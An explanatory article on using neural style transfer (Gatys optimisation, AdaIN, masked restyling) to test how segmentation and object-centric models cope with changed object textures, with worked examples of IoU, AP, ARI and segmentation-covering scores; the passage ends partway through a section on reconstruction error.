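# Neural style transfer as a test of object segmentation under changed texture

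## What is a texture shift, and how is its effect on segmentation scored?

Neural style transfer repaints one picture with the texture and colours of another while roughly keeping the layout of the first. Researchers use it to test segmentation models, which divide an image into regions by assigning each pixel to an object or a class. They train a model on ordinary pictures, give the objects in new pictures unfamiliar surfaces, and measure how much worse the model's outlines become.

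A bronze statue of a horse is a real-life case of the same problem. *Trapped in texture bias?* (Theodoridis, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) mentions such a statue, along with a pedestrian in an oddly textured dress, as things a model may fail to detect even after training on many ordinary horses and pedestrians. An object's mask is the set of pixels that belong to it. The correct mask for the statue is the same as for a living horse in the same pose, because replacing hair with bronze does not move the border between the horse and the background.

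This means nobody has to draw new outlines. Theodoridis and colleagues restyled photographs from COCO, a large public collection of everyday scenes, and scored models against the masks that COCO already supplied. When they restyled whole pictures strongly, however, some outlines dissolved, leaving the objects camouflaged. The stored mask is still correct for such a picture, but the picture contains little evidence for it. They therefore made another version in which the new style stays inside the true masks, so that the contours survive.

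### Kinds of segmentation

Semantic segmentation gives every pixel a class, such as road, sky or horse, so two horses side by side form a single region.

Instance segmentation keeps the two horses apart. The model returns one mask per object, each with a class label and a confidence value.

In promptable segmentation, a user points at something or draws a box around it, and the model returns a mask. *Segment Anything* (Mintun, Ravi and colleagues, 2023) defined this task and introduced the Segment Anything Model (SAM). The task requires a valid mask for any prompt, even an ambiguous one. A user who clicks on a shirt may mean the shirt or the person wearing it, so either mask is acceptable. However, a good mask of the shirt gets a poor score if the annotators outlined the person.

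Unsupervised object segmentation uses no masks or labels during training. It usually relies on an object-centric model, which learns to compress a scene into a small set of vectors called slots, ideally one per object, and to reconstruct the scene from them. The pixels that a slot is responsible for form its mask. These masks have no labels and no fixed order, so a score can only compare one grouping of pixels with another.

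### Texture, colour and shape

A test-time distribution shift is a difference between the images a model was trained on and those it is tested on, with the model left unchanged. In *Generalization and Robustness Implications in Object-Centric Learning*, Dittadi, Papa and colleagues (2022) trained every object-centric model on the original scenes and altered only the test scenes. An object is out of distribution (OOD) if it has a property absent from the training images, and the unaltered objects around it are in distribution (ID). In a texture shift, the object's OOD property is its surface texture.

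Texture here means the local pattern of a surface, described by statistics that do not depend on where each detail lies, so fur keeps the same texture if every hair moves a little. Colour is a property of single pixels and has two parts, a grey value (how light the pixel is) and a chromatic part (hue and saturation). Shape is an object's outline and the larger edges inside it.

Shape, texture and colour are easy to define separately, but isolating them in actual images takes a lot of processing. For *On the Influence of Shape, Texture and Color for Learning Semantic Segmentation*, Mütze, Grabowsky and colleagues (2024) built training sets that each held only some of these cues. To isolate colour, they had to restrict the network to one pixel at a time. For texture, they cut out patches of each class, stitched them into mosaics and used these to fill the cells of randomly divided images, which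 destroyed the original shapes. Each texture set still carries grey values, hue and saturation, or both, because a pattern has to vary in some such property. One of their methods for removing texture smooths the surfaces but keeps the colours, so to get shape alone they used edge maps, which they treat as an approximation. When they trained models on these sets, neither shape nor texture clearly gave better results.

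Style transfer is less selective, because it changes colour and edges as well as texture. Theodoridis and colleagues showed this by comparing colour histograms and edge maps before and after restyling. The colour difference levelled off at a style strength of about 0.3, on a scale where 0 adds no new style and 1 applies it fully. The edges had already changed at 0, because the processing itself does some damage. A drop in score after style transfer is therefore not necessarily caused by the change in texture.

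### Scores based on overlap

Most segmentation scores start from intersection over union (IoU), the overlap of a predicted mask $P$ and a true mask $G$ divided by their combined area:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(P,G)=\frac{|P\cap G|}{|P\cup G|}$$

It is 1 for identical masks and 0 for masks that do not touch.

Mean IoU (mIoU) averages IoU over classes or masks, but it can be calculated in several ways. *SAMRS* (2023), a project that used SAM to label aerial images, reports two. The first is the mean of the separate IoUs. The second divides the sum of all the intersections by the sum of all the unions, which gives large objects more weight. If a small object has an intersection of 5 pixels and a union of 10, and a large one has an intersection of 90 and a union of 100, the first method gives 0.70 and the second gives 0.86.

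For unsupervised models there is the further question of which predicted mask to compare with which object. Mean segmentation covering (mSC), which Engelcke, Kosiorek and colleagues (2019), in *GENESIS*, proposed for object-centric models, takes the best match for each true object and averages over the $M$ true objects:

$$\mathrm{mSC}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\max_{k}\,\mathrm{IoU}(P_k,G_m)$$

Recent papers use the same idea but call it mean best overlap (mBO). *Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning* (2026) reports it alongside a stricter mIoU, in which each predicted mask can be matched to only one true object.

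Average precision (AP) is the standard score for instance segmentation. The model's masks are ranked by confidence, and a mask counts as correct if it has the right class and its IoU with a true object not yet matched reaches a threshold. Plotting precision (the share of masks so far that are correct) against recall (the share of true objects found so far) at each point in the ranking gives a curve, and AP is the area under it. COCO averages the result over classes and over ten thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95.

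To compare models that start from different levels, Theodoridis and colleagues divide by the score on unaltered images:

$$\text{relative AP}_\alpha=\frac{\mathrm{AP}_\alpha}{\mathrm{AP}_{\text{original}}}$$

where $\alpha$ is the style strength. A model that falls from 40 to 20 and one that falls from 20 to 10 both have a relative AP of 50%, although the first still segments better.

### The Adjusted Rand Index

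The Adjusted Rand Index (ARI) works on pairs of pixels and involves no matching of masks. Let $N$ be the number of all pixel pairs, $T$ the number that share a true object, $Q$ the number that share a predicted mask, and $S$ the number that do both. Then

$$\mathrm{ARI}=\frac{S-TQ/N}{\tfrac12(T+Q)-TQ/N}$$

The term $TQ/N$ is the value of $S$ expected by chance, so random groupings score 0 on average and identical groupings score 1. Most work on object-centric models uses the foreground ARI, which is computed only over pixels that belong to true foreground objects.

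Suppose an image has two true objects of 6 pixels each. A model predicts the first one whole and splits the second into two masks of 3. Among the 12 object pixels there are $N=66$ pairs. Each object contributes 15 true pairs, so $T=30$. The predicted masks contain $15+3+3=21$ pairs, all of them inside a single object, so $Q=S=21$. The chance term is $30\times21/66\approx9.55$, and

$$\mathrm{ARI}=\frac{21-9.55}{25.5-9.55}\approx0.72$$

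The mSC is the mean of 1 (the whole object) and 0.5 (the better half of the other), which is 0.75.

If the model instead keeps both objects whole but each mask also includes 6 background pixels, the foreground ARI is 1, because the 12 object pixels are still grouped perfectly, while each IoU falls to 6/12. The table adds 24 background pixels to the image so that the ARI over all pixels can be compared too. It also includes another failure, in which a single mask covers both objects.

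| Prediction | Foreground ARI | ARI, all pixels | mSC | mIoU, one-to-one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One object split in half | 0.72 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Both objects in one mask | 0.00 | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Each mask takes in 6 background pixels | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The two versions of the ARI rank the failures in nearly opposite order. A split object hardly affects the score when the background is included, because 276 of the 306 pixel pairs that belong together are in the background. Excluding the background removes any penalty for masks that spread into it.

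### Does the ARI penalise over-segmentation?

In the example, splitting one object lowered the foreground ARI from 1 to 0.72, a slightly larger drop than in mSC. The ARI therefore can penalise over-segmentation, meaning the splitting of one object into several masks. This contradicts the literal meaning of a claim that recurs in this literature. Dittadi and colleagues, for example, write in the appendix that defines their scores that segmentation covering penalises over-segmentation "unlike the ARI".

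The claim comes from Engelcke and colleagues, who supported it with one image of a block tower. Their model, GENESIS, scored 0.83 on both foreground ARI and mSC. MONet had a higher ARI of 0.89 but an mSC of only 0.50, and its masks were visibly worse. They attributed this mismatch to over-segmentation, which ARI had not penalized. But their caption also describes MONet's masks as merging objects with the background, which is the case in the last row of the table. Foreground ARI leaves out background pixels, and that is enough to explain a high score.

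Zimmermann, van Steenkiste and colleagues (2023) describe the weakness of the ARI more accurately in *Sensitivity of Slot-Based Object-Centric Models to their Number of Slots*. The ARI falls both when a model splits an object and when it merges objects, and you cannot tell from its value which happened. This is because exchanging $T$ and $Q$ in the formula changes nothing. If the true objects had 6, 3 and 3 pixels and the model had merged the two small ones, the ARI would again be 0.72. The paper proposes reporting precision (the share of pixel pairs grouped by the model that belong together) and recall (the share of pairs belonging together that the model grouped), both adjusted for chance. The split object in the example has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.56, which identifies the error as splitting.

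The foreground ARI has a worse problem when an image has only one labelled object. *GENESIS-V2* (2021) points out that one mask over the whole image then gets the maximum score. On the Pascal photographs, *SPOT* (2023) reached its highest foreground ARI, 49.9 out of 100, by putting every pixel into one mask. One mask scores 0 on an image with two or more labelled objects, so the average would be near 50 if about half of the images had only one.

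Practice has shifted somewhat in response. *Dual-State Slot Attention* (2026), which deals with video, reports both versions of the ARI along with mBO and mIoU, and gives more weight to the last two. It also includes constructed failures like those in the table. Splitting the object gave an all-pixel ARI of 0.939 and a foreground ARI of 0.455, while splitting the background gave 0.311 and 0.958. These results go in the right direction, but the exact values deserve some caution because the paper also lists an all-pixel ARI of 0.857 for one mask over the entire image, where the standard formula gives 0 whenever the image contains an object and a background.

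### Why one shift can look both mild and severe

If a new texture makes a model's masks leak into the background without mixing up the objects, the foreground ARI will not change, but mSC may halve. AP can exaggerate a moderate loss because of its thresholds. If the IoU of a horse's mask falls from 0.92 to 0.72, the mask goes from passing nine of COCO's ten thresholds to passing five. AP also depends on the label, so a bronze horse with a perfect outline and the wrong class counts as a miss. A score that compares only masks, as is usual for SAM, would not be affected by the wrong class.

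Object size also affects the score. If a mask extends one pixel too far on every side of a square object 20 pixels wide, its IoU is 0.83. For an object 200 pixels wide, the same error gives an IoU of 0.98. Theodoridis and colleagues score small, medium and large objects separately, partly because 41% of the objects in COCO are small, so a single overall score can hide large differences in loss between sizes.

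Dittadi and colleagues found such disagreements in experiments on models from 2019 and 2020. Even on unaltered scenes, the ranking of the models depended on the score. Slot Attention, one of the four models, had a high foreground ARI but a much lower mSC on three of the five datasets, because it tended to spread the background over many slots. When the texture or colour of one object changed, the foreground ARI often moved only a little, while the reconstruction error (the mean squared difference between the image and the model's redrawing of it) rose sharply. The models could still group pixels that belonged together but could not reproduce a surface absent from their training images. Segmentation covering showed a similar trend to the ARI, but a weaker one. One likely reason is that a mask that already includes a lot of background has a low IoU before the shift, so its IoU has less room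 to fall.

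## How does style transfer give an object a new texture while keeping its outline?

Dittadi and colleagues restyled their test objects with the original 2015 method, which optimises each picture separately and can take minutes per picture. Theodoridis and colleagues had thousands of photographs to process at many style strengths, so they used a 2017 method that takes a fraction of a second per picture. Both methods work on the internal features of a network that recognises objects, and reduce the style picture to statistics that don't record where anything appears in it.

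### Optimising the pixels

*A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style* (Gatys, Ecker and Bethge, 2015) uses VGG-19, a convolutional network trained to recognise objects in photographs. Each layer applies a set of filters, and each filter responds strongly wherever the image contains a particular pattern, such as an edge at a certain angle. The responses of one filter across the image form a feature map, or channel. Let $F_{ik}$ be the response of filter $i$ at position $k$ in some layer.

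The network itself never changes. The method changes the pixels of a new image until its features meet two demands. One is that they should resemble the features $P_{ik}$ of the photograph, position by position. The content loss measures how far they are from doing so:

$$L_{\text{content}}=\frac12\sum_{i,k}\left(F_{ik}-P_{ik}\right)^2$$

Gatys and his co-authors calculated the content loss in a fairly high layer because features from higher layers preserved the objects and their arrangement but not the exact pixels. When they rebuilt photographs from the lower layers alone, they got back almost every pixel, so a content loss calculated there would prevent the texture from changing.

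The other demand concerns the style picture, and it uses the Gram matrix:

$$G_{ij}=\sum_k F_{ik}F_{jk}$$

Each entry takes two filters, multiplies their responses at every position and adds up the products. The entry is large if both filters tend to respond strongly in the same places. The style loss of a layer with $N$ filters and $M$ positions compares the Gram matrix of the new image with the matrix $A$ of the style picture:

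$$E=\frac{1}{4N^2M^2}\sum_{i,j}\left(G_{ij}-A_{ij}\right)^2$$

The full style loss averages $E$ over five layers, from the bottom of the network to near the top.

The procedure starts with an image of random noise. The network computes the image's features, and the two losses are each weighted and added. Backpropagation, the usual method for training a network, then gives the direction in which each pixel should change to reduce the total. Each pixel moves a small step in that direction, and the cycle repeats, typically hundreds of times.

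Usually no image can match both the content and the style completely, so the result depends on the relative weights of the two losses. If the style loss dominates, the image is mostly texture, with hardly any of the photograph left. In the paper, $\alpha$ is the weight on content and $\beta$ is the weight on style. This $\alpha$ is different from the style strength $\alpha$ in segmentation tests.

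### Why the Gram matrix captures texture and not layout

Take a tiny feature map with two channels (the rows) and four positions (the columns), and a second map with the same columns in a different order:

$$F=\begin{pmatrix}1&2&0&3\\0&1&2&1\end{pmatrix}\qquad F'=\begin{pmatrix}3&1&0&2\\1&0&2&1\end{pmatrix}$$

For $F$, the first channel multiplied by itself gives $1+4+0+9=14$, the second gives $0+1+4+1=6$, and the product of the two channels is $0+2+0+3=5$. For $F'$ the same sums have the same terms in another order, so both maps have the Gram matrix

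$$G=\begin{pmatrix}14&5\\5&6\end{pmatrix}$$

The style loss between the two maps is therefore 0. The content loss is 4, because it compares each position with the same position in the other map. So the content loss keeps the horse in place, while the style loss would be the same wherever the texture appeared in the picture.

The matrix does depend on which features occur together. For example, changing only the second channel of $F$ from 0, 1, 2, 1 to 2, 1, 0, 1 raises the product of the channels from 5 to 7.

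Li, Wang and colleagues proved the general version of this in *Demystifying Neural Style Transfer* (2017). They treated the features at each position as one sample, so that an image becomes an unordered collection of samples. They then showed that the style loss is a standard statistical distance between two such collections, the maximum mean discrepancy with a second-order polynomial kernel.

Position is irrelevant only above a certain scale, because a single position in a high layer summarises a whole patch of the image, and the arrangement within that patch counts as texture. Gatys and his co-authors found that adding higher layers to the style loss transferred larger and more complex structures. A painting can therefore add its own short contours to the object. Dittadi and colleagues took their style from Hokusai's *The Great Wave off Kanagawa*, a print full of sharp outlines, and a segmentation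 model could in principle mistake these lines for object borders.

### Adaptive instance normalisation

Li and colleagues also tried a much simpler style loss, which matched only the mean and standard deviation of each channel. The pictures still looked reasonable. Huang and Belongie (2017), in *Arbitrary Style Transfer in Real-time with Adaptive Instance Normalization*, turned this into a method that needs no optimisation for each picture. Adaptive instance normalisation (AdaIN) takes the features $x$ of the photograph and $y$ of the style picture and, in each channel separately, gives $x$ the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of $y$:

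$$\mathrm{AdaIN}(x,y)=\sigma(y)\,\frac{x-\mu(x)}{\sigma(x)}+\mu(y)$$

Suppose a channel of the photograph has the values 1 and 3, so its mean is 2 and its standard deviation is 1. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives −1 and 1. If the same channel of the style picture has mean 10 and standard deviation 4, the new values are $10-4=6$ and $10+4=14$. The larger value is still in the same place. AdaIN rescales and shifts the values in each channel but keeps them in the same positions, which is the main reason outlines tend to survive.

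The result is still a set of feature maps, which a second network, the decoder, turns into a picture. Huang and Belongie trained the decoder on about 80,000 COCO photographs and a similar number of paintings. To compute the training loss, they passed the decoder's picture through the encoder (the first layers of VGG-19). One part of the loss measured how far the resulting features were from the AdaIN output, and the other measured how far their means and standard deviations in several layers were from those of the painting. The trained decoder also works for paintings outside the training set.

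AdaIN took 0.065 seconds to process a picture 512 pixels wide, not counting the encoding of the style picture, while the optimisation method took 47 seconds on the same hardware. AdaIN is still in use because of this speed. Hamscher, Heinert and colleagues (2025) chose it to prepare training images in *Transferring Styles for Reduced Texture Bias and Improved Robustness in Semantic Segmentation*, partly because it needs no separate training for each style.

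However, AdaIN copies the texture more crudely. *In the light of feature distributions* (2021) explains that matching the mean and variance leaves differences in the higher-order statistics. For example, the values 8, 8, 8, 8 and 18 have the same mean (10) and standard deviation (4) as 6 and 14. If the first set describes a painting with a few bright strokes on a dull background, AdaIN can reproduce its average brightness and contrast in a channel without reproducing the sparseness of the strokes. This matters less for a segmentation test than for art, because the surface has to be unfamiliar to the model but doesn't have to reproduce Hokusai's style faithfully.

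### Style strength and two ways of blending

Huang and Belongie made the amount of style adjustable by mixing the feature maps before decoding. With $c$ for the photograph, $s$ for the style picture, $f$ for the encoder and $g$ for the decoder, the image at style strength $\alpha$ is

$$T(c,s,\alpha)=g\big((1-\alpha)\,f(c)+\alpha\,\mathrm{AdaIN}(f(c),f(s))\big)$$

In the example above, $\alpha=0.5$ turns 1 and 3 into 3.5 and 8.5, halfway to 6 and 14.

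At $\alpha=0$ the style picture drops out of the formula, leaving $g(f(c))$, the photograph after it has been encoded and decoded. The decoder only approximates the original photograph, and its small errors in texture and shape, called stylisation artefacts, had already changed the edges in the stylised COCO images at $\alpha=0$.

Theodoridis and colleagues dealt with this by making a second series of images, which they blended in pixel space. Here $t_\alpha$ is the image that feature-space blending produces at strength $\alpha$:

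$$P(c,t_\alpha,\alpha)=(1-\alpha)\,c+\alpha\,t_\alpha$$

At $\alpha=0$ this is the untouched photograph, and at $\alpha=1$ it is the same fully stylised image as in the other series. In between, the original texture shows through, as in a double exposure, and shapes stay intact at higher $\alpha$ than in the other series. Comparing a model's scores on both series was meant to separate the effect of image corruption from that of new texture.

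The two series do not contain equal amounts of style at equal $\alpha$, however. In the pixel-space formula, $\alpha$ appears twice, because the image being mixed in is itself only partly stylised. If the decoder were linear, the amounts would be as follows, with 1 standing for the full amount at $\alpha=1$:

| $\alpha$ | Feature space: new style | Feature space: artefacts | Pixel space: new style | Pixel space: artefacts |
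|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Actual decoders are not linear, so the real amounts differ from those in the table. The table still shows why a better score in pixel space at $\alpha=0.5$ is hard to interpret, because both the artefacts and the new style are weaker there. The cleanest measure of the artefacts is the drop in score from the original photograph to the feature-space image at $\alpha=0$.

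### Restyling a single object

The simplest way to restyle one object is to process the whole image and then copy back only the pixels inside the object's true mask. If $M$ is 1 inside the mask and 0 outside it, and $t$ is the stylised image, the result is

$$R=M\odot t+(1-M)\odot c$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. Theodoridis and colleagues made their object-only images in this way from the stylised COCO pictures. Dittadi and colleagues applied the style to one random foreground object per scene, also through its mask, although their description leaves open whether they stylised the entire scene first.

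The order matters because AdaIN computes its mean and standard deviation from everything it processes. Suppose that in one channel the object has the values 1 and 3 and the background has 5 and 7. The four values have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of about 2.24, so AdaIN turns 1 and 3 into roughly 4.6 and 8.2, instead of the 6 and 14 it would produce from the object alone. The whole image matches the painting's mean of 10 and standard deviation of 4, but the object has a mean of about 6.4 and a standard deviation of about 1.8.

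Seyed, Cansever and Hart (2025), in *Improving Masked Style Transfer using Blended Partial Convolution*, studied how often this is visible. They replaced the convolutions in a different fast style network with partial convolutions, in which each filter sums only over pixels inside the mask. The network needed no retraining. For 500 photographs, each with a random mask and one of 11 styles, a viewer compared the result with ordinary stylisation followed by masking. The partial-convolution version matched the style better in 212 cases, the two looked the same in 283, and the ordinary version was better in 5. Partial convolution also reduced the average style loss from 760 to 449. The benefit tended to be larger when the region's colours differed more from those of the whole image.

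Seyed and colleagues also tried blacking out everything except the object before stylising, but the black pixels then entered the statistics, and the object generally came out too bright.

Earlier methods had already computed style by region. Huang and Belongie showed that AdaIN can run separately on different parts of the feature maps, each with its own style picture, and that the decoder can still process the result. In *Controlling Perceptual Factors in Neural Style Transfer* (2016), Gatys, Ecker and colleagues adapted the optimisation method by multiplying the feature maps by a mask before computing the Gram matrix, to give each region its own matrix. At first, ground texture still appeared in the sky, because filters near the border cover patches that extend into the neighbouring region. Shrinking the masks to include only positions whose whole patch lay inside the region usually gave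 better results.

Copying objects from a fully stylised image weakens a robustness test because some objects receive more of the style than others. A white swan on dark water may get a weaker or more distorted version of the style than a brown horse in a brown field, even at the same $\alpha$. The average loss over a large collection is still informative, but a comparison between two kinds of object may partly reflect their backgrounds.

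### What changes besides the texture

Colour changes because the statistics of the style picture include its colours, so a photograph of a farmhouse restyled after van Gogh also takes on his palette. Gatys and colleagues offered two remedies in their 2016 paper. The first is to restyle only the luminance (the lightness of each pixel) and then restore the photograph's own colours. This preserves hue and saturation, but a single brushstroke may then change colour halfway along. The second is to recolour the style picture before the transfer so that the mean and covariance of its red, green and blue values match the photograph's, though the colour match is often imperfect.

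Either remedy would bring a test closer to isolating texture, though luminance-only transfer still changes how light or dark each part of the object is. Theodoridis and colleagues used neither for the stylised COCO images.

The encoder and decoder degrade fine edges. VGG-19 halves the width and height of its feature maps three times before the layer that AdaIN uses, so each position in that layer corresponds to a block of 8 by 8 pixels. A small object in COCO has an area below 32 by 32 pixels, so it covers at most about 16 of these positions, and the decoder has to redraw its whole outline from them.

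This probably explains what Theodoridis and colleagues found when they compared edges before and after processing. The artefacts damaged small objects more than medium and large ones, and the similarity of small objects' edges to the originals hardly changed between $\alpha=0$ and $\alpha=1$. Most of the damage to small objects was there before any style was added, so tests on them measure the effect of artefacts more than the effect of texture.

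Enlarging the image first should help. To preserve shapes, Hamscher and colleagues scaled photographs up to 1,440 by 1,440 pixels, stylised them, and then shrank them to 480 by 480. Each feature position then corresponds to a block less than 3 pixels wide in the final image. They did this to prepare training data, but the same step would work for test images.

The AdaIN formula also suggests why contours can disappear at high style strengths. Theodoridis and colleagues saw this with some paintings more than others, and for objects of every size. AdaIN multiplies the difference between two positions in a channel by $\sigma(y)/\sigma(x)$, so a channel that varies little in the painting will vary little in the result. If the style's standard deviation in the earlier example were 0.1 instead of 4, the values 1 and 3 would become 9.9 and 10.1. If 1 was the horse and 3 was the field, the two are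 now nearly equal in that channel. If this happens in most of the channels that separated them, the horse is camouflaged, and a model that misses it may have no texture bias.

### The edge that a mask creates

Pasting the stylised object into the original photograph restores its outline against the background, even if the object had vanished completely in the fully stylised picture. But if one painting supplies the style for all the objects in a photograph, two horses standing side by side have no pasted edge between them. An instance segmentation model has to separate them using whatever the style transfer left of their shared border.

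The pasted edge also provides evidence that was not in the original scene. A brown horse in front of a brown hedge may have had a faint outline before pasting, but it has a sharp one afterward. Theodoridis and colleagues describe the masked images as an implicit encoding of the ground truth, because anyone who notices which areas are painted can read off the correct masks. They wanted to know whether models would use this hint. The painted area follows the annotation, even where the annotation is wrong. If an annotator's outline runs two pixels outside the horse, two pixels of hedge are painted too, and a model that traces the paint scores better than one that traces the horse.

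However, *Enhancing Multi-Region Stylization with Interior-Guided Boundary Repair* (Nguyen and Le, 2026) lists halos, sudden jumps in colour and broken textures among the defects that appear where stylised regions meet the rest of the picture. Ordinary photographs rarely contain such seams, so a model may lose accuracy because an object looks cut out, and this loss would be easy to mistake for sensitivity to texture.

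Artists' tools soften these seams. Seyed and colleagues blurred the mask, widened it slightly inside the network and mixed features of the original photograph into the decoder. Together these steps lowered the average colour gradient at the border from 157.1 to 82.65. Nguyen and Le first replace the outermost stylised pixels with colours from further inside the object, then fade from the original photograph at the border to the full style a few pixels in. They compared their method with Poisson blending, a common technique that matches gradients to smooth the transition. Poisson blending left a slightly fainter seam (31.42 against 32.05, lower is better) but let much more style leak between objects, with a leakage score of 0.39 against 0.03.

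Softening the edge has a drawback in a segmentation test because it restores some of the object's original surface right beside the outline that the model has to find. Nguyen and Le fade over 7 pixels in an image 512 pixels wide. In a square object 20 pixels wide, only a core of 6 by 6 pixels would carry the full style, or 9% of the object's area, compared with 86% for an object 200 pixels wide. A hard edge applies the full style to the whole object at any size, but it also marks the outline that the model is supposed to find.

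To check for the effect of the edge, researchers can reverse the mask, so that the background is stylised and the object keeps its own surface. The seam runs along the same line, but the object's texture is familiar. Theodoridis and colleagues made such a set of images, mainly to measure how much models rely on context. If a model does well on these images but badly when the objects are stylised, the seam alone is unlikely to be the cause of the poor performance.

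## What happens when one object in a simple synthetic scene gets a new texture?

An object-centric model stores each object in its own slot, so giving one object an unfamiliar texture should affect only that object's slot. *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* (Dittadi, 2023) notes that earlier papers had largely left this assumption implicit. Dittadi and colleagues tested it in a study first released in July 2021 and published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2022. They checked whether models could still separate the objects, and whether the slots still described the altered object and the others correctly.

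The experiment used two models from 2019 (MONet and GENESIS) and two from 2020 (Slot Attention and SPACE), trained on five datasets of computer-generated scenes. Each model was trained 10 times per dataset, with a different random seed each time, for a total of 200 trained models. The runs were repeated because these models are sensitive to the seed, and an unlucky run may never learn to divide a scene in a meaningful way. All training images were unaltered, and the test sets held 2,000 images.

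CLEVR shows rendered geometric solids on a plain grey surface. Objects Room shows up to three objects in a room with coloured walls, and Shapestacks shows towers of blocks. The other two datasets are two-dimensional. Multi-dSprites shows simple overlapping shapes, and Tetrominoes shows pieces made of four squares. Surfaces in all five datasets are mostly plain.

### How the four models divide a scene

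All four models are autoencoders, which learn by reducing the difference between an image and their reconstruction of it. This training also teaches them to produce masks, because each vector reconstructs only part of the image and a mask has to specify which part.

MONet, which Burgess, Matthey and colleagues (2019), in *MONet*, introduced, removes one region at a time. It keeps track of the scope $s$, the share of each pixel that it has not yet assigned to a region. The scope starts at 1 everywhere. At step $k$ an attention network looks at the image and the current scope and outputs a number $a_k$ between 0 and 1 for every pixel, which gives the mask $m_k$ and the new scope:

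$$m_k=s_{k-1}\,a_k,\qquad s_k=s_{k-1}(1-a_k)$$

The last mask gets whatever remains. If a three-slot model outputs 0.9 and then 0.5 for some pixel, the first mask gets 0.9 of the pixel, the second gets half of the remaining 0.1, and the third gets the last 0.05. Then a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses its input into a small random vector and decodes it, redraws each region separately.

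To find out why this should separate a scene into objects, Burgess and his co-authors trained the VAE with ready-made masks on scenes from Objects Room. The VAE reconstructed the scenes most accurately with the true masks, less accurately with one mask over the whole image, and least accurately with masks from a different scene. So a network that learns its own masks can reduce its error by making them follow objects.

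GENESIS, by Engelcke and colleagues, also finds regions in sequence, but does so in a small vector space. An encoder processes the image once, and a recurrent network produces one mask vector after another. The model decodes these vectors into masks, using the same rule to divide up the pixels. It then combines each mask with the image to compute a second vector for the region's appearance. Because each mask is decoded from a small vector, GENESIS is poor at producing sharp borders.

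Slot Attention finds all regions at once. Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020), in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*, first run the image through a convolutional network to get a grid of feature vectors. The slots start as random vectors. In each of three rounds, the model computes a similarity score $M_{ij}$ between every feature $i$ and every slot $j$ and turns the scores into shares:

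$$w_{ij}=\frac{e^{M_{ij}}}{\sum_l e^{M_{il}}}$$

The model then updates each slot using the average of the features, weighted by that slot's shares. The shares of one feature always add up to 1, so the slots compete for it. With two slots and scores of 2 and 0, the first slot gets 88% of the feature, but with scores of 0.2 and 0 it gets only 55%. A strange texture could produce features that resemble no slot in particular, and the model would still have to divide them among the slots. After the last round, a decoder turns each slot into a small colour image and a mask.

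*SPACE* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2020) treats objects and background differently. It lays a grid over the image, and each cell predicts whether an object is nearby, where its bounding box lies, how deep it is in the scene and what it looks like. The model redraws the contents of each box, including a mask, and puts them in place. A separate module divides the remaining pixels among several background components. These can have any shape, so in principle one can absorb an object that no cell has detected.

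The models also differ in whether the vector that stores an object's surface also determines its mask.

| Model | Source of an object's mask | Does the same vector store the surface? |
|---|---|---|
| MONet | Attention network that reads the image | No |
| GENESIS | Mask vector | No |
| Slot Attention | The object's slot | Yes |
| SPACE | Appearance vector of a grid cell | Yes |

MONet and GENESIS could therefore still produce an accurate mask even if they completely misrepresent the new surface. In the other two models, an error in the vector could distort both the mask and the surface.

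### Three ways to alter one object

To change the texture, Dittadi and colleagues applied the style of Hokusai's *Great Wave* to one random object per scene. The optimisation method they used has no decoder, so it avoids the artefacts that AdaIN's decoder introduces. The edge around the pasted texture is also less of a problem here than in photographs, because a cube on a plain grey floor already has a clear outline.

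For the colour change, they applied random colour jitter to one object, set to 0.5 for brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. In the usual implementation, this multiplies the first three by random factors between 0.5 and 1.5 and shifts the hue by up to half the colour wheel in either direction, so a red block can take on any hue.

The shape change adds a triangle to scenes from Multi-dSprites, whose training images contain no triangles. The shapes in the other four datasets stay the same.

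The new textures differ more from the training images than the new colours do. Objects in Objects Room have random colours, so a jittered colour may well have appeared in training, but no training object has a surface like the *Great Wave*. If changing texture harms segmentation more than changing colour in this study, this difference may be part of the reason. The evidence on shape is even weaker, since it comes from one kind of flat shape in one dataset.

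### The masks mostly survive

Giving one object a new texture moderately lowered the foreground ARI for some combinations of model and dataset. A new colour or shape usually left it intact. Slot Attention on Tetrominoes was an exception, and colour must have been the cause, because the new shape, a triangle, appeared only in Multi-dSprites.

Tetrominoes may be the exception because its pieces come in only a few colours, so almost any jittered colour is new to the model. Slot Attention also stores surface and mask in one vector, so an error in the colour can distort the mask. Both explanations are guesses, and a single exception isn't enough to confirm either. The model performed well on ordinary Tetrominoes images in its original tests, where Locatello and colleagues reported an ARI of 99.5 out of 100 after leaving out one outlying run.

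A moderate drop in ARI can mean that the model segments the altered object very badly, because the score covers every object in the scene and only one has changed. The table below gives the scores for imaginary scenes in which the model segments everything correctly except the altered object. Each scene has three or six objects of equal size on a much larger background.

| What happens to the altered object | ARI, 3 objects | ARI, 6 objects | mSC, 3 objects | mSC, 6 objects |
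|---|---|---|---|---|
| It splits into two halves | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| It merges with a neighbour | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| The background mask absorbs it | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.83 |

When scenes have six objects, a model could split the altered object in half every time and lose only 0.05 in ARI. A nearly unchanged ARI is therefore good evidence that the model still segments the other objects correctly, but weaker evidence that it does so for the altered one. A score for the altered object alone would be more sensitive to errors there.

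The failure in the last row is more worrying because the foreground ARI doesn't detect it at all. Segmentation covering would detect it, and in the experiments covering changed less than the ARI did. Wholesale absorption is therefore unlikely to be the usual outcome, at least for models whose masks were tight to begin with. The evidence is weaker for Slot Attention, whose masks often overlapped little with the true objects even in unaltered scenes.

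### Why the redrawn image suffers more

Dittadi reports that, on unaltered scenes, models with lower reconstruction error also tended to segment objects better, as measured by ARI. The correlation was strong enough on all five datasets that researchers without true masks could use reconstruction error to choose a model. It weakened when one object got a new texture or colour, and the error rose much more than the ARI fell.

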